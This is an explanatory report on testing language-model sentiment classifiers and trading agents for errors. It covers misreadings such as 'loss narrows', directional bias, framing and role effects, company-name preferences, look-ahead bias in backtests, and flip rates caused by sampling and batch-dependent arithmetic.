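# Failures of language models in trading and financial sentiment classification, and how to detect them from inside the model

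## How language models are used in trading, and what counts as a failure

A large language model is a program that learns from very large amounts of text to predict how a passage continues. It can also summarise a document, answer questions about it or sort it into a category, so banks and investment funds use such models on text that moves prices, such as news, company filings, transcripts of calls with investors and statements by central banks. Long before these models, researchers used software to count words from lists of good and bad financial terms. From 2019 they also had FinBERT, a smaller language model with extra training on financial text. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Financial Applications* (Nie, Kong and colleagues, 2024) traces FinBERT's descendants up to the general-purpose models that followed.

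Some of the mistakes that language models make at this work are misreadings that a tired analyst might also make. Others have no real human counterpart, such as when a model "predicts" a share price that was in its training data. Anyone deciding whether to let such a system handle money needs to know which mistakes to test for, and whether the model's internal computations can be used to detect mistakes that aren't apparent from its answers.

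### Three jobs

Sentiment classification means labelling a financial text, for example as positive, neutral or negative for a company or asset. *ChatGPT and Deepseek* (2025) asked ChatGPT whether items from the *Wall Street Journal* meant "GOING UP" or "GOING DOWN", and used the answers to predict stock returns. ChatGPT labelled more than half of the items neutral. The bad-news labels had little predictive power, which the paper attributes to investors reacting faster to bad news. A correct label can therefore be useless to a trader if the price has already moved.

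A second use is to extract figures from filings or compute new ones from them. *The New Quant* (Fu, 2025), a survey of the field, connects this work to trading signals based on surprise, the gap between a reported figure and the expected one. If analysts expected a company to lose $50m and it lost $40m, the surprise is $10m in the company's favour. If the model mistakenly copies last year's loss of $70m, the surprise becomes $20m against the company, and a trade based on it would be in the wrong direction.

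An agent proposes or places trades itself. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design as a loop. The system takes in market data and text (perception), looks up what it stored from earlier decisions (memory), works out a candidate action (reasoning) and turns that into an order (execution). The market's response then becomes input to the next round. An agent typically does the labelling and extraction too, so it inherits the errors from those tasks and can store them in memory.

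### What firms do with them now

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), published on 26 October, reports on a survey of 196 firms by the central bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms' conduct. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 105 of the firms completed the full questionnaire, and 80% of those had deployed AI agents. Most agents support a human decision. Of the firms, 46% had agents that act within fixed rules, and 2% had agents with broad autonomy. No more than 9% expected to let agents execute trades or perform similarly sensitive tasks within the coming year. These results may not hold for the whole sector, since they cover only the firms that took part.

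Hedge funds have taken language models further in research than in execution. Man Group's quantitative unit said in July 2025 that it had begun using a system called AlphaGPT. Bloomberg Law's *Man Group Says Agentic AI Is Now Devising Quant Trading Signals* (2025) describes how the system comes up with trading ideas, codes them and tests them on historical data. The firm had approved several dozen of its signals for live trading, with people overseeing the process, according to Hedgeweek's *Man Group deploys agentic AI for quant signal discovery*. The language model writes a rule as ordinary code, and that code does the trading. The code is much easier to inspect than a model that reads each headline live.

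Sources seem to differ on how much Bridgewater, another hedge fund, lets AI decide. On the page for its research unit, *AIA Labs*, the firm states that its AI systems "now manage billions of dollars", and its risk notice allows for using AI tools directly in allocation decisions. Yet 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *Financial Times* article of 13 November, lists Bridgewater with JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs and Citadel among firms that do not let AI decide trades alone. Michael Sury, who teaches finance at the University of Texas at Austin, writes in *Keeping Humans in the Loop* that a portfolio manager at Bridgewater has to sign off on any trade the system suggests. The two accounts could both be true if "manage" means proposing what to do with the money. Bridgewater's risk notice also warns that the tools' outputs will inevitably contain some error, which could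 be material.

### One headline, from text to profit or loss

The invented headline "Quarterly loss narrows to $40m from $70m" describes a company that is still losing money, but less than before. Most readers would call this good news.

The model receives the headline as tokens, which are chunks of text from its fixed vocabulary. The headline might be split into *Quarter*, *ly*, *loss*, *narrows*, *to*, *$*, *40*, *m*, *from*, *$*, *70*, *m*, though the split varies between models. For each token, the model then looks up a vector, which is a list of typically thousands of numbers.

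Nearly all current language models are transformers. *Beyond the Black Box* (Tatsat and Shater, 2025), a study by two quantitative analysts at Barclays, describes their parts. A transformer represents each token as a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads copy information from one token position to another, and a small network called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms the result at each position. Both add their output to the residual stream, the vector at each position that every layer reads and updates. The numbers a model computes along the way, including those in the residual stream, are called its activations.

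In GPT-type models, each word can attend only to itself and earlier text, so the model cannot use *narrows* when it processes *loss*. It can combine the two only at *narrows* or later, and if it fails to do so, the negative meaning of *loss* remains unqualified.

After the last layer, the model converts the final position's vector into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Suppose the instruction asked for one of three labels, and the logits are 2.0 for *positive*, 1.3 for *negative* and 0 for *neutral*. Raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum for these three labels gives probabilities of about 61%, 30% and 8%. A system that always takes the most probable token answers "positive", while one that draws at random according to these probabilities answers "negative" in about 30% of runs.

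Next, ordinary code turns the label into a trading signal, a number or label that determines what a strategy buys, sells or holds. For example, suppose a positive label becomes +1 and a negative label becomes −1. The strategy buys $100,000 of shares on +1 and shorts the same amount on −1, which means it sells borrowed shares and profits if the price falls. Trading costs $100. If the shares rise 2%, the positive label earns $1,900 and the negative label loses $2,100, so a one-word change in the model's output changes the result by $4,000.

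Something can go wrong at every step:

| Step | The headline, handled correctly | A possible failure |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The system ties the text to the right company and minute | It picks a company with a similar name |
| Reading | "Narrows" reverses the sense of "loss" | "Loss" dominates and the label comes out negative |
| Figures | The loss fell by $30m, or 43% | The model divides by 40 instead of 70 and reports 75% |
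| Label | Positive on every run | Positive on Monday, negative on Tuesday, same text |
| Signal | +1 for this headline, −1 for bad ones | A lean towards "positive" fills the portfolio with purchases |
| Position | $100,000, within the limit | An agent doubles the order on the strength of the 75% |
| Result | The strategy earns or loses on news it did not know | In a test on old news, the model recalls what the price did |

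A losing trade does not belong in the right-hand column. If analysts had expected a loss of only $30m, the shares might well fall on this headline, and "positive" would still be the right answer about the tone of the text, though the wrong one about the price. The tester therefore has to decide first what the correct answer refers to. Sury favours questions about the wording, because the evidence for the answer is mostly in the text, whereas a model asked about the price may draw on what it has read about the outcome.

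### Hallucination, bias and instability

A hallucination is a statement or figure in a model's output that its source material or the facts do not support. The 75% in the table is a hallucination, even though the two numbers it is based on are real. A sentence saying that the company had cut staff would also be one if neither the headline nor any filing mentioned any cuts.

Bias is an error in a consistent direction that remains after averaging over repeated runs. Instability is a change in the output when nothing relevant in the input has changed, such as when the model gets the same headline twice or the same question in different words.

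Repetition treats these last two very differently. Suppose the model scores the headline from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) and a careful analyst would give +0.5. Model A returns 0.9, 0.1, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.7 on five runs. No single run can be trusted, but the average is exactly 0.5. Model B returns −0.3, −0.2, −0.4, −0.3 and −0.3. It looks far more dependable, and its average of −0.3 is wrong by 0.8. Each run can be written as

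score = correct score + bias + noise of that run

and averaging works on the last term only. If the noise is independent from run to run, its spread shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so for model A a spread of about 0.34 on one run falls to about 0.07 for the average of 25. Model B stays 0.8 off after 25 runs or 25,000.

When a model outputs labels instead of scores, running it several times and taking the majority label can make the results more consistent but less accurate. For example, a system might take the majority of five independent runs of a model that labels headlines positive or negative. If each run is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 84% of the time. But if the model leans the wrong way on a certain kind of headline, so that each run is right only 30% of the time, the majority is right only 16% of the time.

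The far end of that scale is the confidently wrong answer, which the model repeats every time someone asks again. Asking again cannot expose this kind of error, which is the main reason to look at anything besides the answers.

### Judging a strategy on past data

Firms usually first see a trading system's results in a backtest, a simulation of a strategy on past data. For example, a backtest that buys $100,000 of shares after each of 200 headlines from 2023 and gains $80 per trade shows a profit of $16,000. If each trade also incurs $100 in costs, the result is a loss of $4,000. Omitting costs can therefore make a losing strategy look profitable, yet only 47 of the 80 trading-agent studies that Xia and colleagues examined in detail report explicit transaction costs.

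The training cutoff is the date after which no text entered the model's training data. A model with a cutoff of December 2024 may have learned what happened after a headline from June 2023, but it cannot have learned what happened after one from March 2025. Look-ahead bias is inflated backtest performance caused by information from after the date of the simulated decision. Language models can introduce this bias in a way older methods could not, because the model may have learned later information in training even if the tester's data contain none. Fu recommends splits that move forward through time, with each document available to the model only from its release. These rules keep later documents out of the input, but they cannot remove what the model learned in training.

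Two numbers summarise most backtests. The Sharpe ratio is the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the volatility (standard deviation) of returns. A strategy that returns 10% a year with volatility of 12%, when the risk-free rate is 4%, has a Sharpe ratio of 6/12, or 0.5. Drawdown is the fall in a portfolio's value from an earlier peak, so a portfolio that rises to $1.2m and then falls to $0.9m has a drawdown of 25%. A language model that remembers the test period from its training data can do well on both measures without any forecasting skill.

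### How much of the model a tester can see

Some checks need only the output text. A tester can run the headline twenty times, check whether the label flips when "widens" replaces "narrows", or recompute the 43% by hand. Tatsat and Shater call this behavioural interpretability. It works on any model the tester can query, including one behind a vendor's interface.

Other checks need the output probabilities. The label "positive" reads the same at 61% probability as at 99%, but a firm might send the 61% case to a person. Not all vendors supply these probabilities. A confidence measure based on them is an output-level signal, as is the model's judgment of its own answer when asked for one.

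Checks on activations need access to the running model, which in practice means having the weights (the numbers set during training) or a cooperative vendor. A tester can then train a simple classifier called a linear probe to spot wrong answers from the activations, break the activations into more readable features with a sparse autoencoder, or alter them mid-run to see whether the label changes. These methods might catch confidently wrong answers, where the text is steady and the probability is high. Tests must establish whether activations give a usable warning in such cases, and should compare them with signals that are easier to obtain.

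That comparison is usually made with AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one, where 0.5 is chance. Two wrong answers and three right ones make six pairs, and a detector that ranks the wrong answer as more suspicious in five of them has an AUROC of 5/6, about 0.83. AUROC does not account for how rare errors are, which matters a lot in use. If 200 of 10,000 labels are wrong, and a detector flags 160 of them along with a tenth of the 9,800 right ones, about six in seven of its 1,140 alarms are false.

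Many firms lack access to the weights and activations of the models where they would most want it. DIGIT reports that outside suppliers provided 53% of the systems that firms in the British survey rated highly material. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that 77% of firms relied on deep technical understanding for systems built in-house, compared with 24% for third-party systems. For highly material third-party systems, 81% relied on the vendor's assurances and the contract, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). A firm that depends on a vendor in this way can still run every test that needs only text, and perhaps those that need probabilities. To use methods that read activations, it would have to switch to a model whose weights it can hold, or persuade the vendor to run them.

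## Testing a sentiment classifier for misreadings and bias

A tester first needs texts with correct labels, but for financial news the correct label isn't obvious. Most published scores come from the Financial PhraseBank, a public dataset of 4,845 sentences from English-language business news. Five to eight people with some knowledge of finance labelled each sentence positive, neutral or negative, and the majority label counts as correct. Vamvourellis and Mehta (2025), in *Reasoning or Overthinking*, break the dataset down by labeller agreement. The labellers were unanimous on 2,262 sentences (47%). On 627 sentences (13%), at most 65% of them chose the majority label.

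Labellers disagreed mostly about whether sentences were neutral or positive. They agreed 98.7% of the time on positive versus negative and 94.2% on negative versus neutral, but only 75.2% on positive versus neutral, partly because company announcements are full of routine optimism. A classifier that labels a neutral sentence positive may therefore be doing no worse than another analyst would, but it has almost certainly misread a negative sentence if it labels it positive.

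Sentences that every labeller agreed on are easier to classify. Karaoglu and Gowda (2026), in *Can News Predict the Market?*, tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, and got 92% accuracy on the unanimous sentences but 80% on the full dataset. A firm that builds its own test set should therefore store every labeller's vote, so that it can report accuracy on both. *SenseAI* (2026) criticises existing datasets for recording the sentiment of a text but not how an expert arrived at it. A one-line reason beside each label takes little time to write and helps a tester distinguish a model's misreading from a careless label.

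The test set also needs enough negative texts. Only 12% of PhraseBank is negative, so a random sample of 500 similar sentences would contain about 62 negative ones. If a classifier correctly labels 90% of those, the standard error is nearly 4 percentage points, and the true rate could plausibly be from 82% to 97%. It's better to add negative texts until there are several hundred, then weight the overall scores to match the natural proportions.

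### Tone and price are different targets

The PhraseBank labellers' task was to judge how each sentence would likely affect the share price in the short term. But they saw only the sentence, and the dataset contains no prices, so the labels record how the news sounds to an investor rather than how the share price later moved.

A price label needs a start time, a window and a rule for how small a move counts as neutral. Karaoglu and Gowda treated a return as neutral if it lay within ±0.5 × σ × √W, where σ is the share's recent daily volatility and W is the number of trading days. For a share with a volatility of 2% a day, the five-day band is ±2.2%, so a 2% gain counts as neutral. With a multiplier of 0.4, the same gain would count as positive, so the classifier's score could change even if its answers stayed the same.

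The researchers tested five models against share price moves, using news about eight companies kept out of tuning. This gave 192 cases, with windows of 1 to 31 days. Always answering "neutral" would have been right 48.4% of the time, and no model matched that. FinGPT, which has extra training on financial news, correctly classifies 98.7% of the PhraseBank sentences on which all annotators agreed, while RoBERTa, a general model without that training, gets 67.3%. On price moves, they scored 38.0% and 37.5%. Shares fell in 38 cases. RoBERTa, which had a lower threshold for negative answers than for positive ones, caught nine of these falls, and the other four models caught one each. The models recognise negative sentences much more reliably than they caught falls, so the falls probably had causes that the tone of the articles didn't reveal. The news came from one free feed with patchy coverage,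 which may also explain some of the failure.

In *Evaluating Financial Sentiment in the Age of AI*, Bisharat and Hean (2026) compared twelve sentiment models, from word lists to language models, on 221 earnings announcements by 15 large American companies and found a similar gap. Several models' scores correlated with the earnings surprise, most clearly when the surprise was large, but none correlated significantly with the next day's return, measured from the close on the day of the announcement to the following close. For companies that report before trading opens, this measure leaves out the first day's reaction, which weakens the evidence on returns.

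A claim about profits therefore needs its own test, and the tests below take tone as the target unless stated otherwise.

### Error tables and a signed bias score

Accuracy doesn't show which way a classifier errs. Suppose that a firm tests two classifiers, A and B, on 200 headlines, of which 60 are positive, 100 neutral and 40 negative:

| Correct label | A says positive | A says neutral | A says negative | B says positive | B says neutral | B says negative |
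|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive (60) | 58 | 2 | 0 | 46 | 12 | 2 |
| Neutral (100) | 28 | 70 | 2 | 2 | 75 | 23 |
| Negative (40) | 2 | 6 | 32 | 0 | 1 | 39 |

Classifiers A and B each label 160 of the 200 headlines correctly, an accuracy of 80%. Researchers often report macro-F1 as well, because it gives rare classes the same weight as common ones. For each class, precision is the share of the classifier's predictions of that class that are correct, and recall is the share of the true cases that it finds. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and macro-F1 is the average F1 across the classes. A classifier that called every PhraseBank sentence neutral would have an accuracy of 59% but a macro-F1 of only 0.25. But macro-F1 is 0.81 for A and 0.80 for B, so it doesn't distinguish them either.

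A signed score measures how far a classifier leans positive or negative. It counts positive as +1, neutral as 0 and negative as −1, and averages the predicted value minus the correct value over all headlines. The correct labels sum to 60 − 40 = +20. A's labels sum to 88 − 34 = +54, so its bias is (54 − 20)/200 = +0.17. B's labels sum to 48 − 64 = −16, so its bias is (−16 − 20)/200 = −0.18.

At $100,000 per trade, as in the earlier example, the strategy would buy $2.0m more than it sold short if the labels were correct. With A's labels it would buy $5.4m more than it sold short, and with B's it would sell short $1.6m more than it bought. If it held all the positions at once and every share fell by 1%, it would lose $20,000 with the correct labels and $54,000 with A's, but gain $16,000 with B's. A 1% rise would reverse these gains and losses. Although A and B are equally accurate, the strategy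 would profit from a rising market with A's labels and from a falling market with B's.

A score can be near zero because errors cancel, as when 20 neutral headlines are labelled positive and another 20 are labelled negative. The score is best reported next to the error table, and it is worth computing separately for each sector and type of news.

### Whether step-by-step reasoning helps

Vamvourellis and Mehta, who work at the asset manager BlackRock, used PhraseBank to test whether a model labels news better if it reasons first. They chose three OpenAI models: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o3-mini, a small model that generates hidden reasoning before every answer. The prompt told the model to act as a financial expert and asked whether the headline was good or bad for the company's share price in the short term, with "UNKNOWN" standing for neutral. It contained no worked examples. One version requested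 only the label, and another requested the label followed by an explanation. The remaining two requested short or long reasoning before the label. The macro-F1 scores were:

| Prompt | GPT-4o, unanimous | GPT-4.1, unanimous | o3-mini, unanimous | GPT-4o, 50–65% agreement | GPT-4.1, 50–65% agreement | o3-mini, 50–65% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 0.895 | 0.890 | 0.797 | 0.561 | 0.552 | 0.504 |
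| Label, then explanation | 0.865 | 0.830 | 0.825 | 0.560 | 0.537 | 0.542 |
| Short reasoning, then label | 0.841 | 0.776 | 0.776 | 0.548 | 0.504 | 0.482 |
| Long reasoning, then label | 0.866 | 0.799 | 0.784 | 0.505 | 0.534 | 0.506 |

For GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, reasoning before the label lowered the score at every level of agreement. The loss was mostly smaller on contested sentences, where the paper suggests reasoning might even help, but neither model improved there. On the whole dataset, GPT-4o with the label-only prompt scored highest of the three, at 0.776.

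The researchers attribute the losses to "overthinking", partly because GPT-4.1 scored lower on sentences where it wrote more. When it reasoned at length, its macro-F1 was 0.820 on the fifth of sentences with the shortest output and 0.490 on the fifth with the longest. This could also be because the model writes more about difficult sentences. The table is better evidence because it compares prompts on the same sentences.

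Some of the "errors" are debatable. Every labeller rated as positive a sentence reporting that an airline's traffic rose by 3.2% and its capacity by 12.2%. GPT-4o agreed when it gave only a label, but with short reasoning it answered "negative", because capacity had grown faster than demand and the planes would be emptier. The labellers also rated as positive a sentence reporting a 1% rise in sales to €29m, including €5.1m from acquisitions. If none of the acquired sales were in the previous year's figure, the older business had shrunk by about a sixth. A model whose label reflects that decline is marked wrong on PhraseBank, though a fund might prefer its answer. The experiment shows that reasoning moved these models away from people's quick impressions.

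The errors also leaned toward positive labels. With the label-only prompt, o3-mini called 43% of the neutral sentences positive, compared with 20% for GPT-4o. In one case, it treated a description of where a property company owned offices as news of expansion. The published error tables give signed bias scores of +0.20 for o3-mini and +0.02 for GPT-4o. GPT-4.1 with short reasoning had almost the same accuracy as o3-mini with the label-only prompt (about 67% for both), but its signed bias score was +0.12.

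### "Smaller loss" and similar phrases

Vamvourellis and Mehta also tested two versions of FinBERT. FinBERT-Prosus's training data included 3,101 PhraseBank sentences, so its score of 0.962 on the unanimous sentences is only a reference point. FinBERT-Tone, which was trained on analyst reports, scored 0.897 on the unanimous sentences, matching GPT-4o, but only 0.436 on the most contested ones.

Both versions misread as negative a sentence saying that a company's third-quarter loss was €0.3m smaller than its second-quarter loss. According to the researchers, FinBERT failed systematically on improvements described in negative words, such as "smaller loss" or "falling costs", while all the larger language models handled them correctly. The researchers suspect that FinBERT relies too much on single words. That explanation fits the outputs, but confirming it requires the word-level methods described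 later.

Testing for this failure requires pairs of sentences that differ in one word: "loss narrows" and "loss widens", "costs fall" and "costs rise", "profit falls" and "profit rises". A pair should count as correct only if both labels are right. A classifier that labels every sentence containing *loss* "negative" would score 50% on the individual sentences in the loss pairs but zero on the pairs. The test should also include pairs with numbers, as in the headline about a loss that narrows to $40m from $70m, and pairs in which the negative word is far from the word that reverses it.

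### What has changed with newer models

On the unanimous PhraseBank sentences, Bisharat and Hean report a macro-F1 of 0.933 for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's commercial model. GPT-4o scored 0.895, though the prompts differed. Qwen 2.5, an open model from Alibaba that can run on an ordinary laptop, scored 0.907, and its accuracy of 92.1% was not significantly different from Claude's 93.6%. Word lists scored 54% to 65%. The unanimous sentences are therefore little help in choosing between good models. General models may also have been trained on them, because the dataset has been public since 2014. The contested sentences, the pairs and the firm's own recent headlines are better tests.

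The advice against using reasoning has also weakened. *Task Complexity Matters* (Huang and Wang, 2026) compared reasoning and non-reasoning versions of seven model families on film reviews, product reviews and 27 kinds of emotion, none of it financial text. Models that developers had retrained to reason never beat the originals on film reviews. DeepSeek-R1 scored 19.9 points below the model it was based on, but the gap disappeared when the prompt included examples. In newer models that let the user switch reasoning on and off, switching it on improved results in 9 of 14 comparisons on film reviews, 6 of 14 on product reviews and 12 of 14 on emotions. Whether reasoning helps with financial headlines therefore seems to depend on the model, so a firm should test its chosen model with and without reasoning.

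### Framing, roles and other people's opinions

"We kept 92 of our 100 clients" and "we lost 8 of our 100 clients" state the same fact. *Managing LLM Bias in Investing* (CFA Institute, 10 September 2026) describes an experiment on whether this kind of difference in wording affects a model's evaluations. The researchers sent 900 prompts to each of nine OpenAI models, across ten scenarios that included credit defaults, concentration risk and stress tests, and changed only whether the wording was positive or negative. The wording had the strongest and most consistent effect when the subject was drawdown or client retention. The institute's summary gives no effect size, so a firm has to calculate its own by subtracting the average score for the negative versions from the average score for the positive versions of the same facts.

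Telling the model to avoid bias, or defining framing bias in the prompt, made little difference. Framing bias fell most when a person rewrote the prompt to present both the positive and the negative side. Using a second language model to detect and restructure slanted prompts also worked in most cases, but no better than the person. The second model is more realistic for a feed of thousands of headlines, but it needs its own error table.

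Auburn University's *testing how ai makes investment related decisions* (2026) reports that researcher Stace Sirmans also found framing effects and anchoring, a pull towards a number mentioned earlier.

Sensitivity to framing is a mistake if the firm wants to know whether the facts are good, but not if it wants to measure how upbeat a company's management sounds. Companies write their own press releases, and in Bisharat and Hean's data, the four open general models gave earnings releases average scores between 0.64 and 0.79 on a scale from −1 to +1. Those companies may simply have had good quarters, but favourable wording probably contributed to the scores.

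The instructions around the text can also shift the label. In *The Analyst in the Prompt*, Asaad, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) had twelve models score 3,575 company filings from −1 (bearish) to +1 (bullish) while the prompt assigned a role such as short seller or risk manager. The models were told to keep the score neutral and put any personal advice in a separate field. The four roles with the strongest matched effects still moved the neutral score by 0.20 on average, ranging from 0.02 for one Gemma model to 0.40 for Llama 3.1 8B. When every role received identical passages, 69% of the shift remained, so the models were mainly judging the same evidence differently. When the prompt described the user as worried about losses instead of telling the model to be a short seller, the effect typically shrank by 73%. A tester should therefore run the classifier with the exact system prompt it will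 have in deployment, and again with a plain one.

Financial text often includes someone else's verdict, such as an analyst's rating, which a classifier may copy instead of judging the rest of the text. *Fin-Bias* (2026) tests for this by deleting the analyst's rating from the first sentence of a report or replacing it with a fake one. In one example, a Llama 3 model followed the analyst's rating when the report included it but gave a different rating when it was deleted.

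### Preferences for companies and sectors

Most models' training text covers some companies far more than others, and some of that text is praise. Chuang and Yang (2022), in *Buy Tesla, Sell Ford*, tested BERT, an early language model from Google, and a version of FinBERT by having them fill the blank in "We should ___ the Tesla stock". The researchers repeated this with the names of 2,653 American companies and compared the probabilities of "buy" and "sell". An unbiased model would give each about 50%. FinBERT's average for "buy" was above 90%.

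The differences between sectors were much smaller. In BERT, real-estate companies were 1.9 percentage points below the others and materials companies 2.2 points above. The experiment shows that names affect these models, but the strong lean towards buying may come mostly from the sentence itself. The researchers didn't report a control with an invented name to test this.

Lee, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *Your AI, Not Your View*, moved closer to an investment decision. For each of 427 large American companies, another model wrote equal numbers of arguments for buying and for selling. Each argument predicted a move of 5%, up or down. The model under test had to choose "buy" or "sell" ten times per company, with the arguments in random order, and the researchers repeated the whole procedure three times. The score is

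(buys − sells) / (buys + sells)

so 0 means no lean, and +0.92 means 96 buys in 100 decisions. Three of the eleven sectors show the range:

| Model | Technology | Financial services | Consumer defensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Mistral Small | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
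| GPT-4.1 | 0.13 | −0.14 | −0.23 |

Five of the six models favoured technology over every other sector, and all six tended to favour larger companies. The models had to choose "buy" or "sell" based on equally balanced arguments, so neither answer was wrong on any single decision. But a portfolio built on hundreds of these decisions would hold too much technology stock because of a preference that nobody at the fund had chosen.

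Later models are still biased. In *Your AI, On a Dial*, Park, Kwon and colleagues (2026) used the same score on five open models and found the largest buy bias in Qwen3-8B and Llama 4 Scout. When they brought these two models to a neutral score by adjusting one internal number, about 30% of the models' decisions changed. In a test on about 150 American stocks, *Uncovering Representation Bias for Investment Decisions in Open-Source Large Language Models* found that Qwen models were more confident about large and highly valued firms.

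### Swapping the names

A buy-or-sell test doesn't show whether a classifier labels news differently because of the company it names. *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (2026) cites Glasserman and Lin, who showed that company names can interfere with sentiment prediction, and Nakagawa and colleagues, who measured the effect company by company.

A firm can measure it by changing nothing except the name. The tester takes a headline such as "Acme's quarterly profit falls 4%", replaces the invented name with each real company in turn, and records the label every time. For one company, the name effect is the average of

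label with the real name − label with the invented name

over many headlines, again with positive as +1, neutral as 0 and negative as −1. Suppose that a real name raises the label by one step in 6 of 40 headlines and lowers it by one step in 1. The effect is (6 − 1)/40 = +0.125. But if changes up and down were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 6 to 1 would still occur one time in eight, so 40 headlines can't settle the matter. With 160 headlines, 24 raised and 4 lowered, the effect is the same size and chance would produce such a split less than once in 5,000 tests. A firm that checks 50 names should expect two or three to look suspicious at the usual 5% level by luck alone. It also needs to repeat the runs with the invented name, because some labels change even when the text doesn't.

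The headlines have to mean the same thing for every company. A quarterly loss of $40m would be a shock at Apple but routine at a young biotechnology firm, so a model that scores the two headlines differently may be right. Percentages are safer than dollar amounts, and the events should be possible for any company on the list. It also helps to include both good and bad news, because a company's name may raise the score only when the news is bad.

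If the test finds a large effect, the firm can hide names from the classifier, which CFA Institute recommends where appropriate. Other details may still identify the company. *Epistemic Blinding* (2026) had a model rank S&P 500 companies with and without their ticker symbols, and normalised all the financial figures because market value and sector together can identify most of the largest companies. Hiding names also removes information that a correct label sometimes needs. In a takeover story, the replacements for the names must still distinguish the buyer from the target, since the same news is often good for one and bad for the other.

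## Measuring how often the answer changes for no reason

Models sometimes give the same text a different label on a second run, so when a label changes after a tester swaps a company's name, the name may not be the cause. Four other causes are common: the system may draw its answer at random, the server's arithmetic may differ slightly between runs, someone may have changed the prompt in a way that shouldn't matter, or the provider may have changed the model. Each cause needs its own test because the remedies differ, but the same measure works for all four.

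### The flip rate

The flip rate is the probability that two runs on the same text give different labels. If the runs are independent and the three labels have probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, then

flip rate = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + p₃²)

If a model gives three labels with probabilities 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, the probability that two independent runs disagree is 1 − (0.64 + 0.0225 + 0.0025) = 0.335, even though the model gives its most likely label in 80% of runs.

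If the vendor doesn't supply probabilities, the tester can count the pairs of runs that disagree. *Assessing Consistency and Reproducibility in the Outputs of Large Language Models* (Wang and Wang, 2025) gives an example in which three of five runs put a sentence in one class and two put it in another. Five runs make ten pairs, and six of those disagree, so the flip rate is 60%.

An average flip rate of 2% could mean that every headline has a small chance of flipping, or that 4% of headlines are equally likely to get either of two labels and the rest never change. In the second case, a firm could send the unstable headlines to a person. The share of texts whose label ever changed is therefore worth reporting alongside the average.

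A stable accuracy score doesn't show that a model's flip rate is low. In *QuantEval* (2026), a benchmark of financial tasks, three models' scores for questions and reasoning had standard deviations below one percentage point over three runs. But if a model had an independent 80% chance of getting each of 1,000 questions right on every run, its accuracy would have a standard deviation of only about 1.3 points, while about 32% of its answers would switch between right and wrong between two runs.

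### Random sampling

Most systems have a setting called temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token. The software divides the logits by the temperature before turning them into probabilities. At a temperature of 1, the headline about the narrowing loss has the probabilities given earlier, 61%, 30% and 8%, and a flip rate of 53%. At 0.5, the probabilities become 79%, 19% and 1%, and the flip rate falls to 34%. At zero, the system always takes the most probable token.

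To measure the effect of sampling, the tester runs the same texts at the temperature planned for live use and again at zero, close together in time. The difference between the two flip rates is due to sampling. A fixed seed also removes this variation by making the random draws repeat, but *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that it doesn't remove numerical differences on the server. Coqueret, Llull and colleagues (2026), in *Randomness In Large Language Models*, note that some models don't let the user set the temperature.

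### Numerical differences at temperature zero

Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 comes to 100, because each 0.4 is rounded away, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) comes to 101. A server usually processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. So the same prompt can get a different answer depending on how many other requests arrive with it, as LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains.

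Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, identified this as the main cause in 2025. *LLM Output Drift* (Khatchadourian and Franco, 2025) reports that in one of the lab's tests, a model with 235 billion parameters gave 80 different answers in 1,000 runs of the same prompt at temperature zero. The type and number of processors and the precision of the arithmetic can also change the output (*Same Probe, Different Numbers*, 2026).

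These differences are tiny, so at temperature zero they change a one-word label only if the top two labels are almost tied. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured token probabilities on several kinds of processor and found that the differences were negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 but significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. Longer answers are more likely to change because they contain more tokens. If each token had a one-in-1,000 chance of changing, a one-token label would change in 0.1% of runs, but a 500-token explanation would change in 39% of them. A model that reasons before it answers may therefore be less stable than one that gives only a label.

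The test is to send the same prompts at temperature zero at quiet and busy times of day. A firm that hosts the model itself can also fix the batch size and see whether the answers stop changing. Some serving software offers arithmetic that doesn't depend on the batch, but it's slower. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that needed it cut the throughput of the whole batch by 56%.

### Neutral changes to the prompt

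Listing the labels as "negative, neutral, positive" instead of "positive, neutral, negative" doesn't change what a headline means, so it shouldn't change the model's answer. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) tests for such effects by shuffling and renaming the answer options, among other changes, with three variants of each. If the model reads a table of stocks, a tester can also shuffle the rows, as in *From language-model stock rankings to testable economic rules* (2026).

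Two prompts will sometimes give different labels only because the label varies between runs of the same prompt, so the tester needs to run each prompt at least twice. Suppose a headline's label probabilities are 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05 with prompt A, and 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05 with prompt B. A run of A and a run of B disagree 46.5% of the time. But two runs of A disagree 33.5% of the time and two runs of B 51.5%, which averages 42.5%, so changing the prompt adds only 4 percentage points. In general, the added disagreement is half the sum of the squared differences between the two sets of probabilities. It is zero only if both prompts give the same probabilities for that headline.

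In *Large Language Models as Financial Data Annotators* (2024), changing the prompt reduced agreement for all three models tested, and had a larger effect than rerunning the same prompt or changing the temperature. Those models are now old, but the test is easy enough to repeat on any new one. If a model tends to pick whichever label comes first, rotating the label order between runs turns that bias into noise that averages out.

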